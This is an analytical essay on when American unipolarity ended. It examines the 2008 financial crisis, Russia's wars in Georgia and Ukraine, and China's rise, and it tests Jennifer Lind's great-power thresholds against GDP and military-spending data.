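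Even the recent decline in the dollar's share of reserves is partly an effect of how the IMF measures them. It converts all reserves into dollars, so the dollar's share falls whenever the dollar loses value against the euro, even if no central bank sells anything. In the second quarter of 2025 the share dropped by almost 1.5 percentage points. The IMF's *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (2025) shows that exchange rates accounted for nearly all of that drop.

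Governments also hold many dollars outside their official reserves. Brad Setser and Alex Etra, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), traced large holdings to state banks and public pension funds. They conclude that the world has moved dollars out of official reserves but still holds them. China's banks report $3.3 trillion in foreign assets, about as much as its central bank holds. About 70 percent of Chinese commercial banks' foreign-currency assets abroad are in dollars, compared with 55 percent of China's official reserves in 2019, the last year for which China disclosed the figure.

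Layne was most accurate about defense spending. Congress capped it in 2011 to reduce the deficit, and SIPRI found that by 2014 American military spending was 20 percent below its 2010 peak, after inflation. Part of the drop came from the end of the war in Iraq and troop reductions in Afghanistan, which would have saved money even without the crisis. Spending later rose, reaching $997 billion in 2024, but the American share of the world total has stayed well below its 2007 level, mainly because other countries, led by China, now spend much more.

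Layne was also right that debt would grow. The federal debt held by the public rose from about 35 percent of GDP in 2007 to nearly 100 percent in 2024, when the government spent slightly more on interest than on defense. But the next step in his argument has not happened. Lenders have kept buying the debt, and Washington has borrowed more while raising its defense budget. Debt may still have the effect he predicted if it grows further, but it did not end unipolarity in 2008.

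### The Federal Reserve's swap lines

The crisis started in the United States, but in its worst weeks other countries needed American help. European banks had borrowed dollars for short periods, often from American money market funds, and used them to buy long-term dollar assets such as mortgage securities. When the lenders refused to renew the loans, the banks needed dollars immediately, and the European Central Bank could create only euros.

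The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, solved this problem with swap lines. It gave a foreign central bank dollars for that bank's currency at the current exchange rate, and the two agreed to reverse the trade later at the same rate, with interest. The foreign central bank then lent the dollars to banks in its country and bore the loss if they failed to repay. The Federal Reserve opened the first lines in December 2007, for the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank. By the end of October 2008, 14 central banks had swap lines, and that December they had more than $580 billion outstanding.

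Washington decided which countries got swap lines. Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea received lines of $30 billion each, while China, India and Russia received none. Burrows and Harris (2009), in *Revisiting the Future*, wrote that choosing the recipients was as much a matter of foreign policy as of economics. Both worked for the National Intelligence Council, and Burrows was the main drafter of *Global Trends 2025*, which the paper reconsiders. They believed that the crisis had accelerated the trend toward multipolarity, mainly because the G-20, which includes China, India and Brazil, was taking over from the G-7 club of rich democracies. But they also thought the crisis had disproved the "decoupling" theory that emerging economies no longer depended much on the American one. Emerging stock markets had lost more than half their value in a few months, and even Russia and South Korea,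 which had large reserves, were in serious trouble.

The dollar rose during the panic. Burrows and Harris conceded that the council had perhaps worried too much about the currency, though they suspected that investors were buying dollars to repay dollar debts and not because they considered the dollar safe.

The swap lines are strong evidence against the idea that 2008 made the world less dependent on the United States. They are weaker evidence about polarity, because a country can depend on another's currency and still build a navy. The American government also depended on foreign lenders. *Global Trends 2025* recalled the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain had to withdraw its troops from Egypt because Washington would not support the pound until it did. A large creditor might one day put similar pressure on the United States. China was the obvious candidate, with more than $1 trillion in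 US government-backed securities, but it was reluctant to use its reserves even to rescue other countries. In March 2009 the governor of its central bank proposed replacing the dollar with a reserve currency that no single country issues, but the proposal was not adopted.

The Federal Reserve made five of the swap lines permanent in 2013 and reopened the other nine in March 2020, when the pandemic caused another shortage of dollars. Foreign central banks were therefore still turning to the Federal Reserve for dollars twelve years after the supposed end of unipolarity.

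### Earlier false alarms and Layne's answer

Skeptics also doubted the 2008 date because Americans had heard announcements of decline many times before. The Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg reviewed this history in The American Interest about a year after the crash. By 1989, Huntington had counted four waves of pessimism since the Second World War. Americans worried about Soviet rockets and Soviet growth in the late 1950s, the cost of Vietnam in the late 1960s, the oil embargo of 1973–74, and Iran and Afghanistan at the end of the 1970s.

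The fifth wave came in the late 1980s. Kennedy published *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, his book on imperial overstretch, weeks after the stock market crash of October 1987, and many readers concluded that Japan would overtake the United States. Paul Tsongas, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1992, said, "The Cold War is over and Japan won." By then the Soviet Union had proved to be the overstretched power, and Japan's bubble had burst. A long slump followed in Japan.

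Friedberg compared dismissing the pessimists of 2009 because of these mistakes to betting on a stock because of its past performance. He expected China to narrow the gap over several decades, but disputed how quickly the pessimists thought it would. In 2003 Goldman Sachs had projected that China's economy would pass America's around 2040, and after the crash it moved the date up to 2027. China's economy is still so far behind at market exchange rates that the revised forecast will almost certainly prove less accurate than the original.

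Layne answered that critics had misread the pessimists of the 1980s. Kennedy and others, he argued, had predicted a slow "termite" decline rather than a sudden collapse. Deficits, low savings and military commitments would gradually weaken the United States until the damage became visible early in the next century. The Soviet collapse and the Japanese slump ended the debate without removing any of these problems, and in Layne's view the 2008 crisis had proved the pessimists right. The United States also faced a rival with four times its population, which it had not in the 1980s.

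The answer is fair to Kennedy, who was writing about the long run. China also does differ from Japan, which had about half as many people as the United States and would have needed to become about twice as rich per head to have a larger economy. But termite decline is very hard to disprove, because it is compatible with twenty good years as well as a single bad one, as long as the deficits continue. The argument gives a reason to expect trouble eventually, but not to date the end of unipolarity to 2008 in particular.

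### Cause of decline, or the moment when people noticed

The two roles Layne gives the crisis need different evidence. If the crash caused American decline, power should have shifted faster afterwards than it otherwise would have. If it only drew attention to China's rise, the distribution of power could have continued on much the same path while opinions about it changed suddenly.

There is some evidence that the crisis itself weakened the United States' relative position. American output never returned to its pre-2007 path, and the government took on debt that it would otherwise have avoided. China lost much less output at first. Friedberg sensibly proposed that the crisis would matter little for the international system if all the major powers returned to their earlier growth rates, and more if some recovered better than others. None of them quite returned to those rates, but the United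 States recovered better than Europe or Japan, and China kept growing faster than all of them, though more slowly than before. The crisis therefore probably sped up China's catch-up with the United States by a few years, a modest effect on a process that had been under way since the 1980s.

The change in opinion was larger, but part of it came before the 2008 crisis. Friedberg placed the peak of confidence in American power in May 2003, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat in Iraq. By the summer of 2006 the British writer Timothy Garton Ash had declared the unipolar moment over, and that November Krauthammer himself thought American power was "past the apogee". Both were reacting to the failures of the occupation of Iraq, but those failures had little effect on the distribution of resources.

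The crash then gave people who already doubted American power an event to point to, as did Russia's war with Georgia the month before. Stuenkel, in *Book review*, a 2015 review of a book by Brooks and Wohlforth, wrote that for many people the crisis "symbolized the beginning of the end of unipolarity". "Symbolized" is the right word, because the crisis mostly changed when people expected China to catch up, and governments act on such expectations. If Chinese leaders became bolder after 2008 because they believed that American decline had begun, the crisis affected how the two countries behaved, even though China was still far from matching the United States.

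## Dating the end by Russia's wars in Georgia and Ukraine

In August 2008, Russia invaded Georgia, a small neighbor whose army the United States had been training. Washington protested but did not fight. Several writers concluded that unipolarity had just ended, after nearly 17 years. The same reasoning gives two later dates for anyone who finds Georgia too small a case. Unipolarity lasted a little over 22 years if it ended when Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and a little over 30 if it ended when Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

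This dating assumes that the only pole in the system should be able to stop other states from changing borders by force. On this view, if a major power changes them and gets away with it, the United States is no longer the only pole. The argument uses the outcome of a war on Russia's border to measure power worldwide, and most of the debate is about whether that is legitimate.

### Putin's Munich speech

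Vladimir Putin rejected unipolarity at a security conference in Munich on February 10, 2007, eighteen months before the war in Georgia. *The Putin Manifesto*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called the speech "an anti-American blast without equal in the post-Soviet period".

In the Kremlin's transcript, *2007 Putin Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference* (2007), Putin defined a unipolar world as one with a single center of authority, force and decision-making, or "one master, one sovereign". He said that such a world had been proposed after the Cold War but "did not take place", and that it was both unacceptable and impossible. By Monteiro's definitions, Putin was describing a hierarchy under a hegemon, not unipolarity. The United States never had that much control over other states, so Putin could be right that no such hierarchy existed, and the world could still have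 had only one pole. Many of his complaints imply that the United States was very strong. He objected to wars without United Nations approval, NATO's expansion and plans for missile defenses in Europe, all of which Russia had failed to prevent.

Putin's one argument about resources was that the combined GDP of China and India at purchasing power parity was already larger than America's, and that this economic weight would inevitably turn into political influence. He did not argue that Russia itself was catching up. The GDP comparison matched the estimates of the time, but that December the World Bank cut its estimate of China's output by about 40 percent, which put their combined GDP well below America's.

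### Georgia, 2008

South Ossetia and Abkhazia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s, and Russian peacekeepers had been stationed there since. On the night of August 7, 2008, Georgian forces attacked the South Ossetian capital and killed some of the peacekeepers. Russia responded with a much larger force, which advanced into the rest of Georgia. The fighting lasted five days. Moscow then recognized both regions as independent states and kept its troops in them. The United States flew Georgian soldiers home from Iraq and sent aid.

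The risk-analysis company RANE (2008) argued that Moscow had welcomed a chance to show that it could invade Georgia while the United States and Europe "could not respond". According to RANE, neither could counter the invasion militarily, and Europe needed Russian energy more than Russia needed to sell it. The American Interest's *Georgia Postbellum* (2009) also made a claim about one region, concluding that the time of "virtually unchecked American power in the region" was over.

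Others drew conclusions about the whole international system. The Himalayan Times' *Georgia Graveyard of unipolar world* declared that one power could no longer enforce its will on every continent. MercatorNet's *The real world order* dated the end of the post-Cold War world to August 8, 2008, while conceding that the war itself was not of major significance. *Georgia*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, made the clearest argument. It reasoned that the whole world is America's sphere of influence in a unipolar world, so unipolarity ends as soon as Russia can carve out a sphere of its own. The post treated the war as a signal of this change rather than its cause, and added the qualification "if there ever was such a moment".

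Dating the end of unipolarity by Russia's wars in Georgia and Ukraine has a serious problem. In 1992, Russian troops helped separatists in Transnistria break away from Moldova, and Washington did not stop them either. If unipolarity requires the United States to keep Russian forces out of Russia's neighbors, it ended within a year of the Soviet collapse. Openly invading another state was bolder than helping separatists, but American power had the same limit in both cases, because the United States would not fight a nuclear-armed state near that state's borders over a country it had not promised to defend.

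Kagan (2008) argued in *Putin Makes His Move* that Russia's war in Georgia marked the return of an almost nineteenth-century style of great-power competition, in which governments use armies to get what they want. This is easier to defend than the claim that the war ended unipolarity, because it could be true however many poles there are.

A better argument from resources starts with Russia's economic recovery. Tooze (2018) paired the invasion with the financial crisis and argued that global growth had not necessarily strengthened the unipolar order, because truly comprehensive growth "breeds multipolarity". Russia's economy grew from about 2 percent of the size of America's in 1999, just after a currency collapse, to 11 percent in 2008, largely because of high oil prices. This recovery helps explain why Moscow could afford the war, but Russia was still far from parity with the United States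 by any standard.

### Crimea and Wright's unipolar concert

In February 2014, after mass protests drove Ukraine's president from office, Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea. Russia annexed it in March and then backed an armed revolt in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east. When Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons left on its soil in 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia had promised to respect its borders but not to defend them. The United States and its allies imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014, but these did not reverse the annexation.

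In *The Rise and Fall of the Unipolar Concert*, Thomas Wright, then a scholar at the Brookings Institution, argued that the debate about polarity "obscures more than it clarifies", because governments can respond to the same distribution of power in different ways. He found it remarkable how little the other major powers did after 1991 to check the United States or revise existing arrangements. He compared this to the Concert of Europe, the nineteenth-century system in which the great powers managed the continent together. In Wright's "unipolar concert", the United States set the agenda and the others followed.

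Wright thought this arrangement had broken down. He cited Russia's intervention and pressure in Georgia, Ukraine and Armenia, and its incursions into the airspace and waters of NATO and EU members. Russia's annexation of Crimea was the first in Europe since the Second World War to be based on a claim to lost national territory. China was also pressing its claims in the South China Sea and building weapons designed to keep American forces at a distance.

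This account fits the evidence from Georgia and Crimea better than the claim that unipolarity had ended, because a state can leave a concert without becoming stronger. But Russia may never have been a willing member. In *The Return of Realpolitik*, Wohlforth (2015) pointed out that American alliances exclude the states they are directed against, so Russia and China could never fully join the American-led order. He saw "the willingness of these governments to press their case more forcefully" as new, but not Russian anger about NATO's expansion or China's maritime claims. On this view, the concert looks more like a period when Russia was too weak to object effectively.

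### The invasion of 2022 and the reply

In February 2022, Russia attacked Ukraine from several directions and tried to take Kyiv. American intelligence had predicted the attack, and President Joe Biden had threatened severe sanctions while ruling out sending troops to fight. The United States failed to deter Putin with this threat, and it failed to persuade most of the world to join the sanctions that followed. China and India bought much of the oil that Europe stopped buying.

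Brooks and Wohlforth replied in their 2023 article that the invasion was itself a sign of Russian weakness. In the 1990s, when American primacy was at its peak, Russian officials assumed that Ukraine would end up as a reliable ally. Three decades later Russia was fighting to get back what it had then taken for granted, and it was not winning against a country with a tenth of its economic output. Even a quick victory would have barely changed the distribution of power, they argued, because Ukraine's economy was only about the size of Kansas's.

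They also stressed that Ukraine was not an American ally. In 2015 Wohlforth had already defined a superpower as a state that can credibly guarantee the security of others in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. By his test, a "one-superpower world" would end if a second state could do the same, or if other great powers made the American guarantees impossible to sustain. Georgia and Ukraine had no such guarantee, so neither war met either condition. An attack on Estonia that Washington left unanswered would come much closer to doing so. Russia has not attacked a NATO member, and Finland and Sweden joined the alliance after the invasion.

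The test usefully makes the argument possible to disprove, but it excludes almost everything Russia has done since 1991. Brooks and Wohlforth were less convincing when they called the sanctions "devastating". Russia's economy shrank slightly in 2022, then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years, mostly because of spending on the war. Their further claim that sanctions have damaged its long-term prospects may still prove right.

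### Russian power in figures

The percentages below are calculated from the World Bank's GDP data and SIPRI's estimates of military spending, both at market exchange rates.

| Russia as % of the United States | 2008 | 2014 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 11 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Military spending | 9 | 13 | 12 | 15 |

Russia's economy was smaller relative to America's when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 than when it invaded Georgia in 2008. Its military spending rose relative to America's, but by 2024 that spending took up about 7 percent of Russian GDP, twice the American share. Lind sets the threshold for a great power well below parity, and Russia's military spending still falls short of it.

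Market exchange rates understate Russia's military spending, as they do China's. At purchasing power parity, Russia's economy was nearly a quarter the size of America's in 2024, and converting its whole military budget the same way would bring it to almost half the American figure. That conversion overstates Russia's spending, because low wages don't make advanced electronics cheap. But the lower prices Russia pays for much else help explain how it has kept such a costly war going for so long.

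Russia also has about as many nuclear warheads as the United States, which is the main reason Washington will not fight it directly. By Monteiro's standard, though, Russia is only a major power. Its longest operation in a distant region, in Syria from 2015, was small and did not prevent the Syrian government's collapse in December 2024.

### The war in late 2026

Russia still holds about a fifth of Ukraine, and the front has hardly moved for months. *Why 2026 Proves Russia Can't Win on the Battlefield in 2027* (Pape, 2026) puts Russia's gains in 2025, its best year since 2022, at 1,865 square miles, less than 1 percent of Ukraine. Russia did worse in 2026. A Ukrainian offensive that began in late May pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometers in the northern Donbas, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026). In September and October, Russia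 lost more ground than it took, and its autumn attempt to break through near the town of Dobropillia has so far failed.

Estimates of how much territory Russia gained or lost in November conflict. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, that Russia made a net gain of just under 20 square kilometers. Viktor Kostenko (2026), on the Ukrainian news site DSnews, reported that Ukraine retook 88 square kilometers and that Russia had a net loss. Either change is tiny for a month in which, by the estimate of Ukraine's General Staff, 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded. Kyiv has an interest in high figures, but *Russian Blood and Treasure* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also found enormous losses, with about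 1.4 million Russian casualties by mid-2026, including 450,000 dead.

Diplomacy is stuck too. American envoys brought the two sides together in Abu Dhabi on November 10 and 11, and they agreed on a large prisoner exchange. But Moscow still demands that Ukraine withdraw from the rest of the Donbas, and Kyiv refuses (Cole, 2026, *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted*). President Volodymyr Zelensky is willing to freeze the war on the current lines, according to *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* (Zoria, 2026). By December 4 the parties had set no date for another round, and Britain and France were accusing Russia of "blatant stalling tactics" (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*).

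Those who think unipolarity is over can point out that after almost five years the United States has neither reversed Russia's conquests in Ukraine nor ended the war, and that a freeze would let Russia keep land it took by force. Brooks and Wohlforth's side can answer that Russia, supposedly a pole, has failed in that time to defeat a much poorer neighbor. Both descriptions are accurate because they concern different things, American influence and Russian resources.

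### Resources, influence or willingness to take risks

The wars mostly weaken the case that Russia had the resources of a great power. Its army performed far worse in 2022 than most Western analysts had expected, so anyone who ranked Russia as a great power because of its army has reason to reconsider. The wars are better evidence that American influence had declined, since Washington failed to deter Russia three times. But Transnistria suggests that American influence over Russia's neighborhood was already limited when the American lead over other powers was near its widest.

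Russia's willingness to take risks changed the most. Moscow went from helping separatists to fighting a five-day war in Georgia, then to annexing Crimea, and finally to trying to conquer Ukraine, a country of about 40 million people, while its economy grew little or not at all relative to America's. The wars are therefore much better evidence of when Wright's concert broke down, in 2008 or 2014, than of when unipolarity ended.

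A state's willingness to take risks can still depend on resources, including those of other states. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that Moscow and Beijing became bolder because the American lead had narrowed, from total to "partial" unipolarity. But the lead narrowed because of China's growth, not Russia's, and Chinese purchases of Russian oil have since helped pay for the war in Ukraine.

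## Dating the end by China's rise

China is the only country that has gained enough on the United States since 1991 to be a plausible second pole. Even Brooks and Wohlforth, who think unipolarity continues, agree that China's growth has narrowed the American lead. But China grew steadily for decades, so no single year stands out. Dating the end of unipolarity by China's rise therefore requires deciding how strong a state must be to count as a pole and then finding the year China became that strong.

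Lind's 2024 article sets the most explicit threshold and concludes that the world is now bipolar, but it does not name the year of the change. Annual data show China crossing that threshold in 2013, so by this standard unipolarity lasted a little under 22 years. Mearsheimer's latest chronology dates the end of unipolarity to 2016, and Yan dates the start of bipolarity to 2019.

### How Lind sets the bar

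Lind starts with a list of great powers that scholars compiled during the Cold War and does not define power herself. She treats the list as correct and asks how strong the states on it were. She takes this approach because, as she explained to Kot in *Jennifer Lind*, an interview in St Antony's International Review, scholars disagree about what power is but largely agree on which states were great powers in a given period.

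The list of great powers covers 1820 to 1990. It starts with Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia, and later includes Italy, Japan and the United States. For the Cold War, it consists of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Germany and China. The leading state is Britain until 1890 and the United States from 1900. For one year in each decade, Lind divides every other great power's GDP and military spending by the leading state's. This gives 76 ratios for GDP (at purchasing power parity) and 92 for military spending.

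Lind then checks whether each measure separates great powers from other countries. GDP and the composite measure both do. Military spending also works well, since middle powers typically spent only 2 to 13 percent as much as the leading state. GDP per person does not, because many small countries are rich and the Soviet Union never got above 37 percent of the American level.

For each measure that passes, Lind sorts the ratios from lowest to highest and sets aside the top and bottom quarters. The middle half is the "normal range" for a great power, and a rising state has to reach at least the lower end of that range to qualify. The table compares these ranges with the Soviet Union at its peak and with China in 2023. All figures are percentages of the leading state's level.

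| Measure | Normal range | Median | Soviet Union at its peak | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 | 44 | 130 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8–28 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 100 | 32 |

(Lind's article also gives the Soviet peak as 37 percent of American GDP in one place. This looks like a slip for GDP per person, because 44 percent multiplied by 37 percent gives the composite score of 16.)

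The typical great power had about a quarter of the leading state's GDP and half its military budget. Lind concludes that it is a mistake to ask whether China will overtake the United States, because much weaker states have competed with the leader for decades. In a later article, *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025), Lind found that only China and the United States meet both the economic and military thresholds. Germany and Japan are wealthy enough but keep their armed forces small, and India and Russia also spend too little on their militaries.

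Doubts about Chinese statistics do not change this result much. The composite score depends on the square of GDP, so if China's true GDP were only half the official figure, its score would fall from 36 to 9 percent, which is still above the threshold.

The comparison with the Soviet Union is less convincing. China's composite score is more than twice the Soviet peak, but Japan's score in 1980 was 32 percent, exactly twice that peak, and Japan was not a pole. The Soviet Union was a pole mainly because of its armed forces, and military spending is China's weakest measure.

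Lind answers that the Soviet Union spent 12 to 14 percent of its GDP on defense, while China spends 2 percent or less. China could afford more. At 2025 market exchange rates, it could reach the historical median for a great power by spending about 2.3 percent of GDP, and match the American defense budget by spending about 4.9 percent. But Lind does not count Germany and Japan as great powers, because they have not turned their wealth into military strength. By the same rule, China should get credit only for the forces it pays for now.

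### The year in which China crossed the bar

The dates below are calculated from the IMF's estimates of GDP at purchasing power parity and SIPRI's estimates of military spending at market exchange rates. The IMF revises its estimates often, so the dates for the composite measure could be off by a year or so.

| Measure | Lower bound of normal range | Year China crossed it | Median | Year China crossed it |
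|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17% | 1991 | 27% | 1996 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8% | 2007 or 2008 | 15% | 2010 or 2011 |
| Military spending | 23% | 2013 | 48% | Not yet |

GDP alone dates the end of unipolarity implausibly early. China's GDP rose from just under 17 percent of America's in 1990 to 18 percent in 1991, so it crossed Lind's threshold in the year the Soviet Union dissolved, which leaves no unipolar period. China's economy was large in 1991 because the country had more than a billion people, most of them very poor. At market exchange rates, China crossed the threshold in 2005, but Lind's thresholds come from figures at purchasing power parity, so the comparison is not quite fair.

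The composite measure gives a later date because China's low income per head lowers its score. Lind puts China's composite score at 2 percent in 1990 and has it passing 8 percent in 2002. With the IMF's figures, the score is less than 1 percent in 1990 and passes 8 percent in 2007 or 2008. The results differ because Lind uses the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates, which put China's output in this period considerably higher relative to America's than the IMF's figures do.

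Military spending was the last threshold that China crossed, so it determines the date. China spent 3 percent as much as the United States in 1991, 7 percent in 2000, 13 percent in 2008, 22 percent in 2012 and 26 percent in 2013. Congress was cutting the American budget at the time, but the cuts did not determine the year. If the United States had kept spending at its 2010 level, China would still have passed 23 percent in 2013. China's military spending stayed at around 2 percent of GDP, and it grew because the economy did rather than because China made a special effort to arm.

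The ratio rose for five more years, to a peak of 37 percent in 2018, and then fell to 31 percent by 2024. SIPRI (2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion in 2025 and the United States $954 billion, which makes the ratio 35 percent. China is well above the lower bound but has never come close to the median. If a rival must be as strong as the typical great power of the past on every measure, unipolarity has not ended.

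That result depends on comparing military budgets at market exchange rates. Lind cites an estimate that correcting for lower Chinese prices would add "well over $100 billion" to China's military spending in 2021. The correction would bring China to about the median that year. If SIPRI's earlier figures are too low by the same proportion, China passed the lower bound in 2010 or 2011 instead of 2013.

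The year 2013 is therefore approximate. China's military spending was still within the range of a middle power in 2007 and was within the range of a great power in 2013. Lind's data don't show when between those years China became a great power.

### Whether the method finds a unipolar world

A method for dating the end of unipolarity should also show unipolarity in the years when almost everyone agrees it existed. Otherwise its result for China would mean little. The table applies Lind's thresholds to 1995 and 2005, again as percentages of the American level.

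| Measure | Bar | China, 1995 | China, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17 | 27 | about 45 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8 | under 2 | about 5 |
| Military spending | 23 | 4 | 9 |

China fails on two of the three measures in both years. No other country passes on military spending either. Japan came closest in 1995, with 17 percent of the American figure, and Britain in 2005, with 10 percent. The method therefore correctly identifies only one great power in each year.

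The finding of unipolarity in 1995 depends entirely on military spending, since Japan, Germany and France cleared both economic bars that year, and China and India cleared the one for GDP. Japan did not miss the military bar by much. It spent about 0.9 percent of its GDP on defense, and a little over 1.2 percent would have put it above 23 percent of the American budget, though the unusually strong yen inflates the Japanese figure. Japan would still have had far too few soldiers to pass Lind's separate test for military personnel, which China has always passed easily. But the measure is fairly crude, because a modest budget increase could have brought a country with a small, defensive army close to counting as a great power.

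Russia now raises the same problem. Its military spending rose to an estimated $190 billion in 2025, or 20 percent of the American total, only three percentage points below Lind's threshold. At purchasing power parity, it would be well above the threshold. Lind places Russia at the low end of the normal range on the composite measure, so with a somewhat larger budget and army Russia would count as a great power and the world as multipolar. Russia would reach that status after failing for nearly five years to defeat Ukraine, a failure that Lind cites as evidence that it is not a great power. The gap between American and Russian spending may well widen again before then. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *SIPRI global military spending rise continues* attributes most of the decline in American spending in 2025 to the absence of new military aid for Ukraine, and Congress has approved more than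 $1 trillion for 2026.

### The trouble with the list

Lind's list counts China as a great power from 1950 onward. If the list is right, China was already a great power when the Soviet Union collapsed, and by Mearsheimer's definition unipolarity never began. If the list is wrong about China, Lind's thresholds are based partly on cases that should have been excluded.

Lind acknowledges in a footnote that scholars agree less about the period after 1950. Waltz, for example, counted only the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers. Lind therefore applies the finished thresholds to the Cold War, and they exclude the doubtful cases. In the interview with Kot, Lind said that China had considerable military power at the time but was "incredibly weak economically", while Britain, France and West Germany had the wealth but did not turn it into great military power. The thresholds leave two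 great powers, as most scholars would expect.

The solution is a little circular, because Lind uses the list to set the bar and then uses the bar to correct the list. The list includes Britain, France, Germany and China as great powers. In SIPRI's figures for 1990, the first three each spent 11 or 12 percent as much as the United States on their militaries, and China spent 3 percent. Removing cases like these would probably raise the bar for military spending, and China would then have crossed it later than 2013, if at all. The size of the effect is hard to judge without redoing the calculation. Lind reports that adding data from after 1990 changes the results very little, but that doesn't test the effect of removing these cases.

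Even with a better list, a quarter of the ratios for acknowledged great powers would fall below the bar on any measure, because the bar is set at their 25th percentile. For military spending, that is about 23 of the 92 ratios. Countries that were not great powers rarely scored above the bar on military spending, so passing is stronger evidence that a country is a great power than failing is that it isn't. The method therefore gives a good reason to think that China is a great power now, but a weaker reason to think that it was not one in, say, 2009.

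Even so, Lind's approach is better than choosing a threshold by intuition, because others can test an explicit threshold on other years and countries. It also avoids the historical objection to the parity standard. Scholars who think unipolarity continues reply that China still falls short in technology and global reach, which neither GDP nor a military budget measures directly.

### Tunsjø's two gaps and Yan's date

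A great power is not necessarily a pole in a bipolar system, since several much weaker states could all be great powers at once. To address this, the Norwegian scholar Øystein Tunsjø examines both the gap between the United States and China and the gap between China and the third-ranking country in *The Return of Bipolarity in World Politics* (2018). According to the publisher's summary on Bookmate, the system is moving toward bipolarity because the first gap is narrowing and the second is widening. Tunsjø takes the idea from Waltz and Hans Morgenthau and also applies it to the Cold War. On this view, the Soviet Union was a superpower partly because it was so far ahead of Britain, the third-ranking state.

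Lind uses the same definition to argue that China is a superpower. This definition, unlike the parity standard, explains how the Cold War could be bipolar.

The definition also suggests a date, although Tunsjø's book describes a trend. One simple test is whether China is closer to the United States than to the third-ranking country. In 2010, the American economy was about 2.5 times as large as China's at market exchange rates, and China's was only 7 percent larger than Japan's. By 2015, the American economy was 1.6 times as large as China's, which was 2.5 times as large as Japan's. China therefore pulled away from the group behind the United States in about five years. In 2025, its economy was almost four times as large as that of Germany, which now ranks third.

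Military spending gives a less stable answer. China was closer to the United States than to the third-largest spender only from 2016 to 2021. In 2018 it spent 3.4 times as much as Saudi Arabia, then third. By 2025 it spent only 1.8 times as much as Russia, while the United States spent 2.8 times as much as China. Russia's war budget has closed much of the gap between China and third place, though few people would say the war has made Russia a potential superpower.

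China has also stopped closing the economic gap with the United States. *Bipolarity is Back*, a 2021 article by Eurasia Group's chairman, Cliff Kupchan, put China's GDP at 67 percent of America's in 2019 and 71 percent in 2020, at market exchange rates. It cited an IMF forecast of 74 percent for 2021 and noted that many sources expected China to pass the United States within two decades. But the ratio had fallen to about 64 percent by 2025. A strong dollar and higher American inflation explain part of the fall, but China's growth has also slowed. Lind had expected slower growth and does not think it threatens China's rank, because China's economy is so far above the threshold for that rank.

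Kupchan's case for bipolarity was mainly economic. Kupchan saw a trend toward military parity only in the Asia-Pacific, where China was catching up in air power and missile coverage, and still gave the United States the lead in projecting force and running joint operations. These limits matter less when China is compared with the Soviet Union. Lind points out that the Soviet military also focused on its own region and could not have contested the Atlantic with the US Navy.

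At the start of 2020, Yan published an article in the Chinese journal *Contemporary International Relations* whose title translates as "The bipolar world begins in 2019". That date would mean unipolarity lasted about 27 or 28 years. It also fits his 2012 forecast that the system would become bipolar within about ten years.

But China had not met the conditions behind that forecast. By 2019 its GDP had reached only two thirds of America's instead of equaling it, and it had no formal alliance with Russia. So either the conditions were stricter than necessary or Yan announced bipolarity too early. The figures don't explain why Yan chose 2019 over the years just before it. China's military spending was 37 percent of America's in 2018 and 36 percent in 2019. The trade war that began in 2018 and the American campaign against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei had made the rivalry much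 more open by then, but those were changes in policy.

### What Washington said about China

American officials began to describe China as a rival of comparable rank a few years after it crossed Lind's threshold. In January 2016, President Barack Obama told Congress that the United States was the most powerful nation on Earth and that "it's not even close". President Donald Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2017 said that great-power competition had returned, and described China and Russia as revisionist powers that wanted to shape a world opposed to American values and interests. The National Defense Strategy of January 2018 put competition between states ahead of terrorism as the main concern of American security policy.

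The Biden administration kept the emphasis on competition but distinguished China from Russia. Its 2022 National Defense Strategy called China the "pacing challenge", meaning the rival against which the Pentagon should measure its forces. That year's National Security Strategy called China the only competitor that both wanted to reshape the international order and increasingly had the power to do it.

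Trump's second administration published another National Security Strategy in December 2025. It put less emphasis on great-power competition and more on the Americas. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter lists dominance in the Western Hemisphere and deterring China in the Indo-Pacific among the strategy's key goals. The document also described the US-China economic relationship as one between "near-peers", which is closer to a statement about polarity than anything in the earlier strategies.

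These documents are better evidence of what Washington believed than of how strong China was. Chinese military spending was 34 percent of America's in 2016 and 35 percent in 2017, so the balance of resources hardly changed between Obama's speech and Trump's first strategy, although the presidency changed hands. The 2017 strategy also put Russia beside China, although Russia's economy was then less than a tenth the size of America's. Governments have reasons to name a rival besides its strength, such as persuading Congress to pay for weapons. Still, Washington has continued to treat China as a rival through two changes of party in the White House, and China's growth very likely has something to do with that.

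Lind argues that bipolarity is already visible in how the United States and China behave, because each is trying to keep the other out of its own neighborhood. In the 2025 article, Lind explains American pressure on Panama and Venezuela this way, since Chinese companies had gained a role at the Panama Canal and Venezuela had close economic ties with Beijing. That may be part of the explanation, but the United States also sent troops to Haiti in 1994, when it had no rival. One would expect American pressure on small Caribbean countries under either unipolarity or bipolarity.

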